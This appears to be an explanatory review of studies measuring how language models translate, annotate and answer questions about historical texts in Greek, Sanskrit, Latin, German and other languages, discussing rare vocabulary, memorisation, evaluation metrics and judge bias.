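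Both works have the same author, language and period, yet the average scores for individual passages range from 29 to nearly 100. A single score for "second-century Greek" would not show this variation.

### Rare words

Zainaldin and colleagues attribute the failures to rare terminology. Of the 57 critical errors in the drug book, 20 concerned mineral compounds and 15 plant names. Some of these terms puzzle specialists too, but others have clear English equivalents.

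They counted a word as rare if its dictionary form occurred fewer than 50 times in a corpus of 10 million words of mostly literary Greek. In the two worst passages, about 40% and 43% of the words were rare, compared with 15% to 23% in the drug book's other eight passages. Across all ten, the correlation between the share of rare words and the average score was −0.97.

That figure depends largely on the two extreme passages. Without them, the correlation is −0.71 (p = 0.051). The third and ninth passages have almost the same share of rare words (20.0% and 20.5%) but average scores of 79 and 90. The measure can therefore identify passages likely to score very badly, but it doesn't predict quality precisely among the rest.

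The measure of rarity is also rough. Even in *On Mixtures*, 11% of the words seemed to be missing from the corpus, which is surprisingly high for expository prose. The software that reduced words to their dictionary forms may have made mistakes.

The rarity of terms also varies with genre. A recipe is a dense list of ingredients, so it offers many chances to get a term wrong and little context for guessing its meaning. Researchers could test whether missing vocabulary is the main problem by adding a glossary of the rare terms to the prompt. If the scores for the two worst passages then rose to the level of the others, missing vocabulary would explain the gap.

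### Did the models remember published translations?

The higher score for *On Mixtures* could come partly from memory, since the models may have seen its English translations in training. The best evidence that memory is not the full explanation is that the eight less technical passages from the drug book averaged 91.4, although they had never been translated into English. The models can therefore translate Galen well without having seen an English version of the passage. They could still have learned from a Latin translation, however, because Kühn's 1827 edition, the study's source for the Greek, prints one alongside the text.

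The errors are concentrated in technical terms, which shows that the drug book is hard to translate, but the models' memory of an English translation of *On Mixtures* could still account for some or all of the remaining gap of 4 or 5 points. The study can't separate the effects of genre and memory because the two works differ both in genre and in whether an English translation exists. A better design would add recipes from a work with a published translation and theoretical passages from a work without one.

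Zainaldin and colleagues interpret their BLEU scores as partial support for memory. BLEU automatically counts the short word sequences a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. It was 48.6% lower for the drug book than for *On Mixtures*, and still 47.4% lower after they excluded the drug book's three hardest passages. But *On Mixtures* had two reference translations, which gave its translations more chances to match, while the drug book had only one. The genres also differ in how freely a translation can be worded. The BLEU gap is therefore weak evidence of memory, and the scores were also well below what the researchers would expect from word-for-word copying.

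### What automatic scores miss

The specialists' judgements also made it possible to check the automatic measures. BERTScore compares the embeddings of words in a translation and its reference. COMET is a neural network that has learned from human ratings of translations. These are the scores, out of 100, for three translations from the drug book:

| Translation | Specialists | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
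|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, passage 8 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 85.3 | 73.3 |
| Claude, passage 8 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| ChatGPT, passage 6 | 95.7 | 9.1 | 90.2 | 75.7 |

BLEU scores Claude's failed translation above ChatGPT's excellent one, and COMET gives them nearly the same score. Over all 30 translations from the drug book, BERTScore correlated at 0.85 with the specialists' scores. For *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good, its correlation was −0.10, and no automatic measure did significantly better than chance.

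Studies that compare languages or centuries by automatic scores alone can therefore overstate or understate differences in translation quality. The models' translations of the drug book scored about half as high on BLEU as those of *On Mixtures*. They scored 4.8% lower on COMET, a small difference that does not reflect the 57 critical errors.

### Sanskrit over three thousand years

Sanskrit literature spans about three millennia, so researchers can vary the period while keeping the language roughly constant. Nehrdich, Allport and colleagues (2026), in *Mitrasamgraha*, collected 391,548 Sanskrit passages with English translations by at least 40 people. They labelled each work with one of six domains and one of four periods:

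- Vedic, before 500 BCE
- Epic, 500 BCE to 200 CE
- Classical, 200 to 1000
- Medieval, 1000 to 1800

The periods are broad because scholars can often date a Sanskrit work only to within several centuries. Genre also changes over time, from early hymns to late philosophical treatises, so a lower score on Vedic text could come from its age or from its ritual content. A fairer test would compare treatises from the Classical and Medieval periods, or poems from both.

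The test set's 5,552 pairs come from only twelve works, according to *MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested a more elaborate translation system on 1,000 of the pairs. That is an average of three works per period. For a claim about a period, the work is the natural unit for resampling, and three works are far too few for a useful confidence interval. The larger training portion contains more works, and researchers could test on some of those if they don't fine-tune on them.

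Reference translations also make scores hard to interpret. Nehrdich and colleagues collected seven good human translations of 100 verses of the *Bhagavad Gita* and scored them against one another in pairs. The average BLEU was only 25.2. A model with a similar score might therefore be as good as a human translator, or much worse. Differences in scores between periods could also reflect the styles of the translators who wrote the references.

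Two specialists also chose the best and worst of three machine translations for each of 100 sentences. BLEU scores matched their choices only weakly. GEMBA, in which a language model rates each translation, matched them best. The two specialists' choices correlated at only about 0.55, so no measure could match both closely.

A language model used as a judge may favour models from its own family. Nehrdich and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge for GEMBA, and it also got the highest GEMBA score among the commercial models tested without added examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on BLEURT, which does not use a language model as judge. This could be a coincidence, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a judge from the same family as their translation models gave scores 2 to 7 points higher than an unrelated judge did.

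The unrelated judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a different weakness in that its scores varied little, with averages between 85.2 and 85.9 for all twelve versions of their system. Its scores may also fail to reflect real differences between periods, so specialists should first check the judge on translations of known quality from each period.

### Three classical languages and a broad claim

*A Case Study of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization for Classical Languages in LLMs* (Akavarapu, Terdalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and a smaller version of each on name recognition and translation into English in Sanskrit, Ancient Greek and Latin, and on question answering in Sanskrit. The large models did about as well as, or better than, earlier fine-tuned systems on text unlike those systems' training data. The smaller models often struggled. On Sanskrit names, for example, GPT-4o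 had an average F1 of 0.637 across entity types and GPT-4o-mini 0.359, though that test has only 139 sentences.

Akavarapu and colleagues call the test zero-shot because the prompts contained no worked examples and the developers probably had not trained the models on such tasks in these languages. But the models had seen text in all three languages, so the paper's conclusion that their performance "is attributable solely to cross-lingual generalization" is stronger than the evidence allows.

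The argument is based partly on the developers' documentation, which mentions no instruction tuning in these languages, but such documentation is often incomplete. It is also based on the finding that English prompts worked better than Sanskrit ones, as one would expect if the models had learned to follow instructions mainly in English. In Latin and Greek, however, the large models did equally well or better with prompts in the language itself. Akavarapu and colleagues attribute this to especially strong transfer, assuming that large and small models had similar instruction tuning. Comparing prompt languages can't test the claim if either result counts as support for it.

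Contamination is another possible explanation. Several of the datasets were released before the models' training cutoffs, and Akavarapu and colleagues suspect exposure in the Greek translation test, where scores were unusually high. A later release date would not rule out contamination for classical works, such as those by the famous authors in EvaLatin 2026, because the texts and their translations may have been online for decades.

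The three translation tests also differ in period. The Greek and Latin texts are old, but the Sanskrit sentences come from a collection that Nehrdich and colleagues describe as contemporary prose. The Sanskrit scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on ancient Sanskrit, and comparing the three languages would mix the effects of language and period.

One of the experiments isolates a single factor, the script. Akavarapu and colleagues gave the models the same Sanskrit sentences in Devanagari, the script also used for Hindi, and in Roman letters. Switching to Roman letters lowered BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.179 to 0.165 for GPT-4o, from 0.193 to 0.148 for Llama 405B and from 0.120 to 0.063 for the smallest model, Llama 8B. Language, period and content stayed the same, so the difference must come from the script, including any effect of how often the models had seen Sanskrit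 written in each one.

The question-answering test helps to separate knowledge from reading. It has 1,501 Sanskrit questions about the *Ramayana*, an epic, and a work on traditional medicine. The models answered once from memory and once with four passages that a search program had retrieved from the Sanskrit originals. The shares of exactly right answers, with instructions in English, were:

| Model | From memory | With retrieved passages |
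|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The passages contained the answers to only 607 of the questions. If all of GPT-4o's improvement came from those, its accuracy on them rose by about 25 percentage points, which is good evidence that it can extract information from Sanskrit. Its answers from memory are weaker evidence that it understands Sanskrit, because it could have learned the plot of the *Ramayana* in English. Llama 8B did worse with the passages, so supplying the source doesn't help a model that can't read it well enough.

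### Weather records in German and Latin

Medieval weather records allow a comparison of two languages within roughly one period. The historical climate study *Who Warmed the Archives?* includes 485 quotations from about 800 to 1532, with 104 in Latin and most of the rest in German. Human annotators marked 2,769 events in them, using 68 labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash's zero-shot F1 scores for these labels, mentioned earlier, were 0.32 in Latin and 0.41 in German. With three worked examples, it scored 0.45 and 0.50.

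Latin had more standardised spelling and almost certainly more training text than medieval German dialects, so neither factor explains why it scored lower. The gap was smaller with examples, which suggests that part of the problem was how to apply the labels to Latin descriptions. But the Latin and German quotations describe different events and may come from different centuries, and the study gives no confidence intervals. Chronicles that exist in both languages would allow a better comparison.

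The main part of the study uses mostly German text from 1500 to 2000. Six models read 702 quotations and estimated how warm the month each one described had been, on a scale from −3 to +3 relative to a historical baseline. The correct values came from climate historians. Relative to these values, every model's estimates became warmer as the texts became more recent, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century.

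The average error did not grow steadily with the age of the text. Gemini's estimates were 0.33 points too cold for the 16th century, 0.27 too cold for the 18th and 1.01 too warm for 1900–1949. Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 0.68 too cold for the 16th century, almost exactly right on average for the 19th and 0.52 too cold for 1950–2000. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so these averages don't show in which century the individual estimates were most accurate. The year of the text explains only 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors.

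Even a small drift of this kind matters to a climate historian, because it could look like real warming. Correlation, the usual measure of success, would not reveal it. On 20th-century texts, Gemini's estimates had a correlation of 0.32 with the correct values, the same as a simple statistical model based on word counts, but their average error was almost twice as large (1.72 compared with 0.90). The two error figures come from slightly different sets of quotations.

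The researchers suspect that the models apply a present-day expectation of warmth. When they removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini", the trend barely changed in the four models they retested. The trend therefore doesn't depend on explicit dates, but old spellings such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow) still reveal a text's age. The sources also changed over time, from chronicles to newspapers. Repeating the test with modernised spelling would show whether the models respond to the language or to the content.

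Some of the errors may be unavoidable. One quotation reports a flood in July 1983, a month with the highest possible value of +3, but a reader could hardly guess from a flood that the month was exceptionally hot. The study doesn't include a comparison with human readers, so it isn't clear how much better a model could do.

### Asking about events in two languages

When a model gives a wrong answer to a non-English question about a past event, it may not know the fact or it may not have understood the question. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes by asking the same question in English and in the language of the country where the event happened.

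The questions cover notable events from 2015 to April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's lists for 22 countries and the world as a whole. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 17,370 questions in English from the news reports and other sources that the lists cite. It then translated the questions about 16 of the countries, which added 6,076 in local languages. Nine models answered without seeing the sources, and DeepSeek-V3 marked the answers. Its marks matched a human's on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

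The difference between a model's accuracy on American events in English and on, say, Ethiopian events in Amharic has two parts:

total gap = (US events in English − Ethiopian events in English) + (Ethiopian events in English − Ethiopian events in Amharic)

The first part can't come from a failure to read Amharic, because both scores are for English questions. In English, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the American level for 12 of the other 21 countries, and up to 41 points below for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some events happened after the models' cutoffs, but even for events before 2023, nine countries had gaps of at least 20 points.

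Missing knowledge is the most natural explanation, although the questions may also differ in difficulty. Only 31 English questions concern the Congo before 2023, so the Congo score for that period is imprecise. A model may also be able to recall a local fact only in the local language, as the results of ECLeKTic suggest. In that case, the English score underestimates its knowledge.

The second part of the gap, between English and the local language, was small in most places, averaging under 3% for 10 of the 16 countries. Accuracy fell sharply only in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. The models may read these languages poorly, but the drops may also come from errors by DeepSeek-V3, which translated the questions and judged the answers and may itself be weak in these languages. The Papua New Guinea comparison also uses only 59 questions in each language. Qwen2-72B had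 the largest average drop outside English because it refused to answer more often.

Adding a passage that contains the answer, as in the Sanskrit test, would separate these explanations better. Over many questions, the common patterns would suggest different problems:

| English question | Local-language question | Local-language question with passage | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model lacks the fact |
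| Right | Wrong | Right | It can't retrieve the fact in the local language |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It reads the language poorly, or the translation is bad |
| Wrong | Right | Right | It can't retrieve the fact in English |

Human translators should write the local versions, and the test should record refusals separately from wrong answers.

### When each language has different questions

Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta (2025), in *HistoryBankQA*, cover a longer span of history in ten languages. They extracted more than 10 million dated events from Wikipedia and generated six kinds of questions about dates, durations and order. The test has 535,843 questions. GPT-4o was the best of five models, and some of its scores were:

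| Task | English | German | Hindi | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of one event | 0.488 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.366 |
| Start and end dates of a span | 0.318 | 0.886 | 0.815 | 0.889 |

GPT-4o scores much lower on dating spans of time in English than in Hindi, probably because the questions differ rather than because the model is worse at the task in English. Each language's questions come from its own Wikipedia, so they concern different events, and one small model wrote the English questions while another wrote the rest.

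In all nine languages other than English, GPT-4o also did better at giving two dates than at giving one. This would be surprising if the events were equally difficult and both tasks required the model to remember dates, so the duration questions may involve better-known events or contain clues to the answer. Mandal and colleagues suggest that the differences between languages depend partly on how each Wikipedia presents dates, but their design can't test this. Translating one set of questions into all ten languages would remove the problem.

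Some tasks are also hard for reasons that have little to do with language or period. In English, GPT-4o correctly chose which of two spans began first in 84% of cases, but gave the right number of days between two spans in only 13%. Counting the days requires exact dates and arithmetic, so a low score on that task is poor evidence that a model knows little history.

### Older periods are not always harder

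*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) varies the region and period but keeps the language of the questions constant. It uses 36,000 data points about some 600 societies, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each question asks whether a characteristic such as writing was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a society at a given time.

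The seven models' balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46% for GPT-4 Turbo. Like the HIPE-2026 score, balanced accuracy gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model that always answers "present" scores 25% however common that answer is. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary accuracy is higher, at 53.0% according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page. Both measures count an answer as wrong if it is right that a society had writing but wrong about whether the evidence is direct. Merging the four answers into "present" and "absent" would measure knowledge of the past separately from knowledge of the evidence.

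The models did better on earlier periods. This may be because some questions about early societies are easy, such as whether a Bronze Age society had gunpowder. Balanced accuracy corrects for a model that always gives the same answer, but not for differences in difficulty. Regional differences were smaller. The more advanced models scored lowest on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. The underlying scholarship is mostly in English, so both the benchmark and the models may have had less evidence about some regions.

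All seven models are now old. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, all but one of them newer, on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. These two models did about equally well on Polish and world history, but the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history. Since all the questions were in Polish, this difference must come from their content, not the language. The exams and official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them.

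Here too, the oldest period was not the hardest, with scores close to the maximum on antiquity. Scores varied most on the 20th century, including communist Poland. One of the hardest questions was which of three documents came first. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 always answered it correctly, while most of the others recognised the sources but could not put them in order.

Rare terms are also difficult outside Greek. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on material about the Chinese imperial examinations. The models were competitive at historical reasoning and writing policy essays, but far worse than historians with reference books at explaining terms and answering factual questions. Giving the models the same books would show how much of that gap comes from missing knowledge.
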